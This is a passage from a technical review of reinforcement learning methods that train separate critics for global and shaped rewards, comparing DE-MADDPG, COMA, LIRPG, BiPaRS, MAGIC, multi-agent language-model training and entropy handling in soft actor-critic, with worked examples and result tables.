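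They also tried adding two established techniques to the split. TD3 trains two team critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the target, because critics of this kind tend to overestimate. Prioritised replay trains the team critic more often on past experiences that it predicted badly. The table gives the average global return, where the best possible score is 0.

| Setting | MADDPG | Split alone | Split and prioritised replay | Split and TD3 | Split and both |
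|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −6.17 | −5.61 | −4.87 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −5.75 | −4.91 | −4.43 |
| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.36 | −2.38 | −2.13 |
| Red carpet | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The headline 55% improvement in the shopping mall is a rise from −7.59 to −4.87. The split alone reached −6.27, so it accounts for 1.32 of the 2.72 points gained, or just under half. It accounted for 41% of the gain with random landmarks and 59% in the street. On the red carpet, every method came close to the maximum, so there is little to compare.

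The baseline had neither of the added techniques. Sheikh and Bölöni argue that they could use these techniques because a shared team critic works like the critic of a single agent. But they also describe MATD3, an existing version of MADDPG with TD3, and did not compare against it. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining gain depends on the split.

The distance rewards suggest that even the gain from the split alone may come partly from the change in the critics' inputs. In the shopping mall, the average distance return was −1.44 for MADDPG and −0.30 for the split alone. DDPG, a simpler baseline in which each bodyguard's critic takes in only that bodyguard's observation and action, scored −0.92. It kept the right distance better than MADDPG despite having less information, though it protected the VIP less well (−9.51). A small critic may learn an easy reward faster when its input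 leaves out the other bodyguards' observations. To isolate the effect of separating the rewards, an experimenter could give each bodyguard two critics that both take in the whole team's information.

Separating the critics also helped when the researchers trained one set of policies for all four settings together, with a variant of MADDPG as the baseline. The global return rose from −6.97 to −5.98 in the shopping mall and from −5.02 to −3.54 with random landmarks, where no version with the added techniques scored as high. With a shared team critic, the critics for 25 bodyguards need about as many parameters as those for 10 under MADDPG.

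### Does the weighting parameter disappear?

Sheikh and Bölöni present the removal of $\alpha$, the weight that MADDPG needed to mix the two rewards, as a further advantage. But the trade-off remains, because adding the two gradients with equal weight makes the same trade-off as $\alpha = 0.5$. The relative influence of the two rewards then depends on their scales.

Suppose stepping closer to the VIP raises the team critic's prediction by 0.05 and lowers the distance critic's by 0.08. The sum falls by 0.03, so the bodyguard stays where it is. If the designer had measured threats on a scale twice as large, the same step would raise the sum by 0.02 and the bodyguard would step closer. Both rewards in this task run from −1 to 0 at each step, which happens to give a workable balance. To put more weight on security, the designer would have to rescale one of the rewards, which amounts to choosing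 $\alpha$.

Other systems set the weight between the rewards explicitly. Burda and colleagues divided the exploration bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns to keep its scale roughly constant, then set coefficients of 2 for the score and 1 for the bonus by hand. *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) trained teams with separate critics for the task and for exploration and added them as $Q_R + \beta Q_F$. Both critics' targets also include an entropy bonus, so the sum counts future entropy $1 + \beta$ times. If an algorithm already adds an entropy bonus, raising the weight on exploration can also change the strength of that bonus.

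Some designers try to avoid the question of scale by normalising each advantage separately before adding them together. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) does this for a legged robot with an arm, using separate critics for walking, moving the arm and timing foot contacts. Contact timing has its own critic because its rewards are comparatively sparse. *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023) also uses one critic per objective, and gives each objective a fixed weight in the policy update.

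Normalising gives a sparse or small reward more influence, but it also discards information about how much each reward matters. In the two-path example, the global advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 become +1 and −1, and the shaping advantages of −0.6 and +0.6 become −1 and +1. They cancel, so the policy learns nothing. The same would happen if path A earned 100 instead of 1. Agent57's result no longer applies, because dividing each advantage by its own standard deviation makes the rewards' weights depend on the current batch.

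The same idea works without a critic. *GDPO* (2026) adapts GRPO, a method for training language models, to several rewards by normalising each reward within a group of answers before adding them. Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt, and each answer can earn 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, so the answers get advantages of +1 and −1 whether one scores higher on both rewards or scores higher on one and ties on the other. Normalising the rewards separately gives +2 and −2 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second, before a final normalisation across the batch. Some of the benefit designers seek from separate critics may therefore come from separate normalisation.

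Using two critics makes the weight $\beta$ easier to change. A matched critic has to relearn its values when $\beta$ changes, just as it does when the designer withdraws the signal. With separate critics, neither target contains $\beta$, although both critics still have to adapt as the policy's behaviour changes.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, use this flexibility after training as well. One critic predicts the return for the goal the agent is pursuing, and another predicts an exploration bonus. The policy maximises $(1-\alpha)Q_{\text{goal}} + \alpha Q_{\text{explore}}$. The researchers vary $\alpha$ at random during training and give its current value to the policy and the exploration critic as input, so one policy learns a range of trade-offs. In a small grid world with sparse rewards, they set $\alpha$ high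 at first so the agent could locate the rewards, then lowered it so the agent could collect them. This worked better than keeping $\alpha$ at zero throughout.

### Reward and cost critics

Research on safe reinforcement learning uses the same design with a weight that adjusts itself. The designer specifies a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and asks for the highest return whose expected total cost stays below a limit $d$. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, describe a version of soft actor-critic, SAC-Lagrangian, that trains one critic on the reward and another on the cost. Leaving out the entropy term, the policy maximises

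$$Q_R(s,a) - \beta\, Q_C(s,a).$$

The algorithm raises $\beta$ when the expected cost is above the limit $d$ and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is below the limit. The designer chooses $d$ instead of $\beta$, which is often easier because a limit on collisions has a clear meaning whatever the scale of the reward. Yang and colleagues point out that the method finds a safe policy only by the end of training and may exceed the limit before then.

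This would suit the bodyguards' distance rule, which the designers care about for its own sake. They could, for example, allow an average of one violation per episode and let the algorithm find the weight. A novelty bonus is harder to treat this way because it is useful only while it leads the agent to more global reward, and the designer rarely knows in advance how much novelty that will take.

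## The case for deriving the shaped signal from a critic of the global reward

Another approach uses a critic of the global reward to set the shaping signal. The critic estimates whether an action improved the global return, and the algorithm raises, lowers or reverses the signal accordingly. A bonus that lowers the global return should then lose its influence without the designer noticing the problem first. However, the critic's errors also enter the shaped reward.

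### Difference rewards

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines cooperative learning as learning in which all agents share a single reward, although each acts only on what it has observed. A team reward of −0.6 does not show whether an individual bodyguard's position helped or hurt.

A difference reward, an idea that Wolpert and Tumer developed around 2000, gives each agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent's contribution:

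$$D_i = R(s, a) - R\big(s, (a_{-i}, c_i)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the team's joint action, $a_{-i}$ contains the actions of agent $i$'s teammates, and $c_i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. Suppose two bystanders pose threats of 0.2 and 0.5 to the VIP, so the team reward is −0.6. If one bodyguard had not been covering the second bystander, that threat would have been 0.75 and the team reward −0.8. The bodyguard's difference reward is +0.2, while a colleague whose position affects neither threat gets 0.

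An agent that raises its difference reward also raises the team reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does. If the bodyguard moves to a better position and cuts the second threat to 0.25, the team reward rises by 0.2 to −0.4. The score without its help is still −0.8, so its difference reward also rises by 0.2, to +0.4. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from teammates. If ten agents make separate contributions that add up to the team reward, each agent's difference reward depends only on its own contribution.

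This argument holds the state fixed, so it can fail over several steps. Suppose a bodyguard can lead the team to one of two places. In the first, the team scores −0.1 with or without the bodyguard's help, so the bodyguard's difference reward is 0. In the second, the team scores −0.3 with its help and −0.9 without, so its difference reward is 0.6. The bodyguard therefore earns more by leading the team to the second place, where it is needed more but the team does worse. Computing the difference over whole episodes would remove this incentive, but the designer would have to replay each episode without the bodyguard.

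### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, computes a similar comparison from a critic. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018. A centralised critic learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected team return after the joint action $a$, and each agent learns from its own advantage:

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'|o_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')\big).$$

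The subtracted term is the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by its policy, with its teammates' actions held fixed. The designer no longer needs a default action or a simulator that can replay the episode.

Suppose each of two bodyguards either blocks a bystander or stands idle, with equal probability. The expected return is −1 if both block, −3 if one does and −5 if neither does. In one episode the first bodyguard stands idle and the second blocks. The expected return of −3 equals the team's average, so an ordinary team advantage is 0 for both. COMA compares the first bodyguard's −3 with −2, the average when its teammate blocks, and gives it −1. It compares the second bodyguard's −3 with −4, the average when its teammate stands idle, and gives it +1.

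Because the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action, subtracting it leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, as long as the agents choose independently given their observations. The same identity applies to a baseline that depends only on the state. COMA also solves the problem of the two places, because the critic's prediction includes the team's later rewards. An action that leads the team to the worse place has a lower value, and subtracting the baseline does not change that. With an exact critic, COMA therefore gives each agent an individual signal without changing the team's objective.

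### Learning a bonus from its effect on the global return

COMA redistributes credit for the global reward. Other methods learn an additional reward, because an agent with limited data, memory or training time may do better on the global reward if it learns from a different one. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduces LIRPG, in which a neural network with parameters $\eta$ produces a bonus $F_\eta(s,a)$ for every action.

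Each round of training has two steps. The first is an ordinary policy update on the shaped reward:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t^{R+\beta F}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\beta$ is the weight on the bonus and $G_t^{R+\beta F}$ is the shaped return from step $t$. In the second step, the algorithm changes the bonus so that this policy update would have raised the global return $J_R$ more. The bonus affects the global return only through the updated policy, so the chain rule gives

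$$\nabla_\eta J_R = \nabla_{\theta'} J_R \; \nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The first factor is the usual policy gradient for the global reward. The second measures how the bonus changed the policy. The old parameters and the global rewards do not depend on $\eta$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\beta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l\, \nabla_\eta F_\eta(s_{t+l}, a_{t+l}).$$

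For example, an agent might choose with equal probability between path A, which earns a global reward of 1, and path B, which earns nothing. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of choosing B, and the global return falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit increase in this parameter. If the agent took B, a bonus one unit larger would have left the parameter $0.5\alpha\beta$ higher and the global return $0.125\alpha\beta$ lower, so the algorithm reduces the bonus for B. If the agent took A, the signs reverse and the algorithm raises the bonus for A.

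Measuring the effect on the updated policy would normally require a new episode, but Zheng and colleagues reuse the old one and correct for the difference in action probabilities. They also train two critics. One predicts the shaped return and helps update the policy, so it is a matched critic. The other predicts only the global return and helps update the bonus.

"On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods" added LIRPG, which learns a bonus reward, to A2C and trained it on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. LIRPG scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games and by more than 10% on nine. But the paper searched for good settings for the learned bonus on each game and plotted the best results, while A2C kept its defaults, so some of the gain may come from the search. LIRPG also did better than a fixed bonus for staying alive on 13 of the games, though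 that fixed bonus was tuned on only two.

Zheng and colleagues did no such search for each task in their tests on simulated robots. They made the global reward harder to learn from by delivering the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs, LIRPG improved on PPO in four of five tasks and did worse in the fifth. They then removed the global reward from the policy's training, leaving only the learned bonus. The agent did about as well as with both rewards in three tasks, worse in one, and better in one. The bonus evidently carried enough information about the global reward to replace it in most of these tasks.

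LIIR, which Du, Han and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same method to teams. Each agent $i$ has its own learned bonus $F_i$ and a proxy critic, which predicts that agent's mixture of rewards, $R + \beta F_i$. The proxy critic guides the update of the agent's policy. A critic of the team reward then supplies the gradient for the bonus:

$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_R = \nabla_{\theta_i'} J_R\; \nabla_{\eta_i}\theta_i'.$$

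LIIR learns a separate bonus for each agent, so two agents can receive different rewards on the same step, but it adjusts both bonuses to raise the same team return. In StarCraft II battles, LIIR generally won more often than other methods, including COMA. LIIR also trained additional networks for the bonuses, so its higher win rate can't be attributed to the choice of critic alone.

### Learning how much weight to give a hint

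A designer who already has a hint can learn how much to trust it instead of learning a reward from nothing. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the hint by a learned weight for each state and action:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = R(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\, F(s,a).$$

A weight of 0 ignores the hint, and a negative weight reverses it. Their method, BiPaRS, treats this as a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The inner problem is to find the best policy for the weighted reward. The outer problem is to find the weights whose resulting policy earns the most global reward. The gradient for the weights is

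$$\nabla_\phi J_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; Q_R(s,a)\right],$$

so a critic of the global reward evaluates the policy that the weights produce. As in LIRPG, a second critic predicts the weighted reward and guides the policy.

The difficult part is working out how the policy depends on the weights. Hu, Wang and colleagues tried three approximations. Explicit mapping gives the policy the weights as an extra input, so the algorithm can differentiate through that input. Meta-gradient learning tracks the effect of the weights through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. Incremental meta-gradient learning also tracks their effect through earlier updates.

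BiPaRS was tested with PPO on a pole-balancing task, where an episode lasts at most 200 steps and the global reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward gave the agent 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the pole's tilt. With discrete actions, over 20 runs, plain PPO reached 170 steps and every method that used the shaping reward came close to 200. Adding the shaping reward directly to the global reward worked about as well as learning its weight.

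The learned weights mattered when the hint was reversed, so that it penalized the agent by 0.1 for reducing the tilt. Agents that added this penalty directly to their reward performed poorly throughout. With continuous actions, explicit mapping reached 130 steps and the two meta-gradient methods reached about 180, close to what PPO had achieved without a hint. With discrete actions, the meta-gradient methods did better than PPO had. The weights had become negative, which turned the penalty into a useful bonus.

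BiPaRS had more trouble ignoring random hints between −1 and 1. With discrete actions, all three versions reached about 150 steps, more than the other shaping methods but fewer than the 170 that PPO reached with no hint. A weight of 0 everywhere would have recovered plain PPO, but the algorithm did not fully find this solution.

A single learned weight for the whole task did better than all three versions when the hint was entirely good or entirely bad, but worse when the hint was good while the pole leaned right and bad while it leaned left. Learning a weight for every state is therefore worthwhile only if the hint's quality varies between states.

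Constraint methods such as EIPO and HEPO also use the global return to control a shaping signal, but they do so by requiring the policy to perform at least as well as a reference policy.

### The cost of the outer loop

An exact solution to the bilevel problem needs to know how the fully trained policy would shift if the weights changed slightly. If $\theta^*$ is the best policy for the weighted reward and $\tilde J$ is its expected return under that reward, then

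$$\nabla_\phi \theta^* = -\left[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} \tilde J\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} \tilde J.$$

The matrix in brackets contains a second derivative for every pair of policy parameters. For a small network with 10,000 parameters, it would have 100 million entries, and the algorithm would have to estimate them from noisy experience and then invert the matrix.

The approximations in BiPaRS avoid this in different ways. Let $n$ be the number of policy parameters, $m$ the number of parameters that define the weights, and $N$ the number of samples in a batch. Hu, Wang and colleagues give the computational complexity of explicit mapping as order $m$ and that of meta-gradient learning as order $N(n+m)$. The incremental version uses second derivatives and has complexity of order $Nn^3$, though they suggest approximations that need less computation.

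LIRPG and meta-gradient learning follow only the latest policy update, which limits the computation needed but also restricts what they can learn. They measure whether a bonus improved the global return after a single update, but a bonus for exploring may improve that return only after hundreds of updates, when the agent finally finds a reward.

The limit is most severe when the agent has never earned any global reward. Every observed global return is then zero, so $\nabla_{\theta'} J_R$ is also zero and LIRPG has no information for improving the bonus. This problem did not arise in the robot tests because they delayed the reward by a few dozen steps at most. BiPaRS is better placed because the designer's hint starts with a weight of 1, so a good hint can lead the agent to its first success before BiPaRS has learned anything about the weights.

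Another option is to train the policy almost to completion before each change to the shaping signal. This gives more reliable feedback, but each change then requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) avoid both this inner loop and second derivatives. They replace the requirement that the policy be optimal with a penalty for falling short of the optimum, and update the policy, the critics and the reward together at different speeds. An entropy bonus makes the inner problem easier to solve, and its weight fades to zero during training.

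The method provably converges, but the guarantee is weak when the final objective has no entropy bonus, which is the problem a designer usually wants to solve. If the entropy bonus stays fixed, the number of samples needed to bring the squared outer gradient down to $\epsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $1/\epsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the final objective omits the bonus, the bound grows as $1/\epsilon^{10}$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the first bound by about 8 and the second by about 1,024. These are upper limits, so training may need far fewer samples in practice.

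### Using the team advantage as a gate

A critic can also correct a bonus without an outer loop. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bonus for influencing teammates, which can encourage coordination when the team reward is rare. But an agent can have a strong influence by blocking a teammate's path to the prey as well as by stepping aside so the teammate can catch it, and only the second deserves credit. MAGIC therefore scales each influence bonus by how good the team's latest step was for the global reward.

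To measure influence, a learned model of the environment predicts what will happen to the teammates after the agent's actual action and after each of usually 64 alternatives. Every prediction starts from the same state and the same teammate actions, and the current policies choose the later actions. The influence score $c_i$ is the average distance between the teammates' predicted situations after the actual action and after the alternatives, usually over three steps.

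The gate uses a critic trained only on the team reward:

$$A_{\text{team}} = R + \gamma V_R(s') - V_R(s), \qquad F_i = \beta\, g(A_{\text{team}})\, c_i.$$

The function $g$ normalises the advantage with running averages and maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The policy and its own critic then learn from $R + F_i$. Yu and colleagues keep the gate's critic separate so that the bonus cannot affect the estimate that sets its size. If the gate used the shaped advantage, a large influence bonus would raise the advantage of its own step, which would increase the bonus further.

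The gate reduces the bonus on bad steps but does not eliminate it. The gate is a sigmoid that equals 0.5 for an average step, 0.88 for a step two standard deviations above average, and 0.12 for a step two standard deviations below. An influence score of 1.5 on the below-average step therefore earns about $0.18\beta$, the same as a score of 0.2 on the above-average step. The bonus is also never negative, so an agent can still earn a small bonus for disrupting a teammate. Because all agents share the same gate, an agent that gets in the way can receive a large bonus if its teammates succeed anyway.

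In experiments on a predator-prey task, removing the gate lowered the average return from 57.6 to 47.3 (five seeds). The table gives the average win rate on three StarCraft battle maps. The standard method without a bonus on these maps was MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| MAPPO, no bonus | 75.6% |
| Influence over one step, with the gate | 82.5% |
| Influence over three steps, without the gate | 84.4% |
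| Influence over three steps, with the gate | 88.8% |

The gate accounts for 4.4 of the 13.2 points gained over MAPPO, and most of the rest comes from the influence bonus itself. But removing the gate also roughly doubles the average bonus if its weight $\beta$ stays the same, since an average step has a gate of 0.5, so some of the 4.4 points may come from the size of the bonus. Comparing against a gate fixed at 0.5 would separate the effect of gating from the effect of bonus size.

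Yu and colleagues also prove that the bonus cannot change the best policy if that policy's global return exceeds every other policy's by more than the largest possible total bonus. With four agents, a maximum bonus of 0.01 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the required lead is 4. The result holds for any bonus with the same maximum, gated or not. The condition is rarely met among stochastic policies, because a slightly different policy usually has almost the same return.

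### Teams of language models

Designers of language-model teams have to choose between training the models on a shared team value and rewarding each model for its own role. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach with methods called MAAC, which train several models that work in parallel. One version has a centralised critic that predicts the team return from the histories of all the models. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) gives this version's advantage as the critic's one-step error $\delta_t$, computed from these joint histories.

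This advantage equals the reward that potential-based shaping gives when the critic's value is the potential. The critic thus turns a reward at the end of the task into feedback on every turn. Suppose the team earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and $\gamma = 1$. If one model shares a fact that raises the predicted chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, that turn has an advantage of +0.3.

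Every model on the team receives the same advantage, even one that did nothing useful on that turn. COMA's comparison would distinguish between the models, but it requires averaging over every alternative action, which is not possible when each action is a whole written response.

In writing, coding and game-playing tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the centralised critic had little advantage when tasks were short or rewards frequent. When tasks were long or rewards rare, methods that used complete returns without a critic needed many more samples, and separate critics for each model had trouble converging. The centralised and separate critics differ in their inputs, so comparing them does not test whether critics should predict individual rewards.

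Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, take the second approach and add the team reward to a reward for each role:

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{local}}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1 without tuning it. They cite DE-MADDPG, the two-critic method from the bodyguard experiment, as one inspiration for mixing rewards, but their own method is a version of GRPO, so it has no critic. Their method compares four responses for each model at each turn, and the team continues from the highest-scoring one.

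In the coding task, one model writes a program and the other writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The tester's local reward is the share of its own tests that a correct reference program passes, which discourages tests with wrong expected answers. But tests so easy that any program passes them would also earn the full local reward. Suppose easy tests earn the tester 1 and leave the team reward at 0.5, while harder tests earn it 0.8 and help the programmer raise the team reward to 0.6. With a weight of $\alpha = 1$ on the team reward, the totals are 1.5 and 1.4, so the tester learns to write easy tests. With $\alpha = 3$, the totals would be 2.5 and 2.6, so it would learn to write the harder ones.

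In presenting MAAC, Liu and colleagues object that designing rewards for each role is complex manual work. A team-value critic avoids this work and can also credit a response for helping a teammate on a later turn. Zhao and colleagues' method compares responses by the reward they earn on the current turn, so a helpful message gets credit only if that turn's reward reflects its benefit.

Even so, the fixed sum worked well in the experiments. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a single trained agent solved 11% of path-planning problems, and a jointly trained pair solved 96% to 97%. Two agents trained separately and then combined solved only 16%. On a coding benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% as a single trained agent and 33.1% as a pair with separately specialised models. These comparisons varied the number of agents and how they trained but kept the same kinds of reward,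 so they show the value of joint training but not how much the local rewards contributed.

MAAC's results also depend on whether a task suits a team. A critic of the team reward can improve how agents work together, but it cannot remove the disadvantage of dividing up a job that one agent could do alone. Chen, Liu and Amato tested MAAC on six two-agent tasks. In a Minecraft bridge-building task, it succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 30.1% for a single agent trained with a critic. The single agent did better in one of the web-search tasks and in a file-editing task, where one of MAAC's models could only read files and the other could only change them. In the file-editing task, the single agent succeeded 66.9% of the time and MAAC 58.9%.

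### When the critic is wrong

All these methods rely on the critic for more than reducing noise. In COMA, an error in the baseline has no effect on average, but the critic also supplies the value of the action the agent took. If the critic overestimates one action by 2 and the agent takes it 10% of the time, the baseline is too high by 0.2 and that action's advantage is too high by 1.8. The agent will take the action more often until the critic learns its true value.

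Critics are usually least accurate early in training, when designers most want help from a shaping signal. If the agents in MAGIC have earned no team reward, the gate's critic predicts almost the same value everywhere, and the small differences between its predictions are mostly noise. Dividing these differences by their standard deviation makes them as large as real advantages. The gate then opens and closes more or less at random until the team starts to earn rewards.

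Giving the critic better information may help. Chen, Liu and Amato extended MAAC with a network that summarises each agent's information and learns to predict the hidden state of the task and the next action of that agent's partner. Success rates or answer scores rose by 8 to 18 percentage points on all six tasks. Both the critic and the agents received these summaries, so the gain may come from better decisions as well as better value estimates.

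The shaped signal can also hurt the team when the critic of the global reward is accurate but another part of the signal is unreliable. MAGIC's environment model becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. When Yu and colleagues extended the predictions from three steps to ten, the average win rate on the three maps fell from 88.8% to 68.2%, below the 75.6% that MAPPO achieved with no bonus. On one map, adding heavy noise to the model lowered the win rate from 95.6% to 82.4%, below MAPPO's 90.5%. The gate was in place in both tests but did not prevent the bad influence signal from making the team perform worse than it did with no bonus.

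## Whether separation makes learning more stable

Sheikh and Bölöni present DE-MADDPG as more stable than MADDPG, but they changed the number of critics and their inputs as well as their rewards. A cleaner test would remove a shaping signal from the critic's target and change nothing else. The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic (SAC) suits this test because standard SAC includes it in both the policy's objective and the critic's reward.

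### Removing the entropy bonus from the critic

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, compared three versions of SAC. In all of them the policy maximises

$$Q(s,a) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy's choices and $\alpha$ is its weight. Standard SAC trains $Q$ on the task reward plus the entropy bonus, so it has a matched critic. SACLite trains $Q$ on the task reward alone, which makes it a global-reward critic. SACZero keeps the bonus in the critic's target but subtracts its moving average, so the critic learns only whether a state offers more or less entropy than usual. On each task the three versions shared all other settings, and most comparisons used nine seeds.

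The simplest task is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, steps left or right, and loses 0.05 on every step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of 0.8 or more move it right. A policy that picks numbers uniformly has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the entropy bonus is about 0.14 per step, which turns the loss of 0.05 into a gain of 0.09.

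The critic therefore learns to value finishing the episode less than continuing it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a gain of 0.09 on every future step adds up to about 9, all of which is lost when the episode ends. Under the task reward, the total penalty is at most 0.2 for walking straight to the end and 5 for staying away forever. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, SAC hardly made any progress, while its value estimates kept rising. SACLite and SACZero both learned the task. When SAC could adjust $\alpha$ during training, it eventually reached a perfect success rate, but more slowly than the other two, because entropy bonuses first inflated its value estimates, which then had to fall.

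Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation. The agent collects bonuses only until an episode ends, so any bonus with a positive average can discourage it from finishing. A bonus with a negative average has the opposite effect, and an entropy bonus can be negative when actions are continuous. When the researchers let the episode continue after the agent reached the right end, all three versions did equally well. Adding the same amount to every step of an endless task doesn't change which policy is best.

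The same problem occurred with a simulated two-legged robot. The robot earns up to 300 for walking to a distant point and loses 100 if it falls, which also ends the episode. After two million training steps, the robot trained with SAC was doing the splits, which kept the episode going without moving it forward. This behaviour began just after one million steps, when most episodes started to reach their limit of 1,600 steps. By about 1.2 million steps, $\alpha$ had fallen so far that the bonus was nearly gone, but the policy took much longer to recover. Robots trained with SACLite and SACZero soon abandoned similar behaviour. Part of the case for a global-reward critic is that a matched critic would need time to unlearn a withdrawn signal, and here the policy needed time as well.

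The results across the larger set of tasks were less uniform.

| Tasks | SAC compared with SACLite |
|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching for and moving objects (4) | Much worse at pushing and at picking and placing |
| Two-dimensional walking, landing and driving (4) | Less consistent, and sometimes helped by a smaller initial $\alpha$ |
| MuJoCo locomotion (4) | No clear difference |
| DeepMind control suite (8) | Much worse on three, about the same on five |
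| Navigation with a safety constraint (6) | Slower on four, and short of the constraint on the two pushing tasks |

The locomotion results do not fit easily with the criticism of the entropy bonus. Three of the four tasks end early if the robot loses its balance, so reward inflation could have appeared, yet the learning curves of SAC and SACLite were very close. This is possibly because a robot has to stay upright to keep earning reward for running, so an incentive to prolong the episode encourages roughly the same behavior as the task itself. The four tasks also come from SAC's original evaluation and used its recommended settings, so a designer who tested SACLite only on them would see no reason to switch.

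### A moving target or an obscured task

Reward inflation at the end of an episode can't explain the robot arm results, because those tasks have no terminal states. Yu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The first is that the critic's target keeps changing, because SAC adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the policy's entropy near a set level, and this changes the average bonus. Suppose the bonus falls from 0.14 to 0.05 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its contribution to every state's value falls from 14 to 5. The critic must then lower all its predictions by 9, even though no action has become better or worse relative to the others.

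Their other explanation is that the bonus obscures the task. Even if its average stays at zero, it makes some states look better than others for reasons unrelated to the goal, so the policy may learn to visit those states.

SACZero helps to tell whether the entropy bonus does harm by moving the critic's target or by obscuring the task, because subtracting the bonus's average removes most of the drift but keeps the differences between states. SACZero matched SACLite at pushing objects with the robot arm, which suggests that the moving target was the problem there. It did worse than SACLite at sliding and at picking and placing, so the bonus probably obscured those tasks too. In the DeepMind tasks, subtracting the average didn't improve on SAC, which also suggests that the bonus obscured the task. SACZero did about as well as SACLite in the navigation tasks, where the algorithm was already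 adjusting the weight on the safety constraint, so the changing entropy bonus was a second source of drift for the critic.

A designer can keep the matched critic and address drift by centring the signal. If the signal obscures the task, the designer has to remove it from the critic, reduce its weight or choose a better signal.

This is the closest available test of the choice of critic, because SAC and SACLite differ in a single term. It is limited as evidence on stability because the curves show averages across seeds, which can hide collapses in single runs. Removing the term also changes what the policy optimises, since SACLite no longer steers towards states where it could act more randomly later. Some of its gain may therefore come from a better objective rather than a critic that is easier to train.

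Some argued for counting future entropy because it makes policies robust. Yu and colleagues tested this by training agents to cross an open square and then placing an L-shaped obstacle in the way. Over 500 episodes, SAC earned an average of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68. SACLite also performed well under the adversarial rewards from Eysenbach and Levine's theory. In these tests, the entropy term in the policy's objective was enough to make the policy robust.

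Earlier comparisons were inconclusive. As Yu and colleagues recount, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel tested both placements with A2C on six Atari games in 2018 and found the matched version "the same or possibly better". In 2020, Vieillard and colleagues found no significant benefit from the matched version in the game Asterix, and a benefit only at certain settings in a pole-balancing task. These studies covered few tasks, and A2C uses its critic differently from SAC. Their results are a reason not to assume that SACLite's advantage carries over to other algorithms.

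### Discrete SAC on Atari

SAC was designed for continuous actions. Its discrete version, DSAC, chooses from a list of actions and has done poorly on Atari games. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) gives the entropy bonus one weight, $\tau$, in the policy's objective and another, $\zeta$, in the critic's target. The default algorithm sets $\zeta = \tau$ and adjusts both automatically. The researchers set $\zeta$ to 0, left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, and trained both versions on 20 games with five seeds each. The decoupled version did substantially better, and they conclude that the coupling was the main cause of DSAC's poor results.

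The table gives the interquartile mean of the final scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. DQN learns action values without a separate policy network. NPG-FKL is the best of the methods that Asad and colleagues derived after finding that decoupling helped.

| Method | Entropy bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NPG-FKL | Policy only | 1.22 |
| DSAC | Policy only | 0.92 |
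| DQN | None | 0.78 |
| PPO | Standard version | 0.68 |
| DSAC | None | −0.01 |

DSAC did better without the bonus in the critic, but it needed the bonus in the policy. In the last row, which removes the bonus from both, DSAC learned nothing useful because its policy settled on a few actions too early. The scores are interquartile means, so rare collapses would barely affect them.

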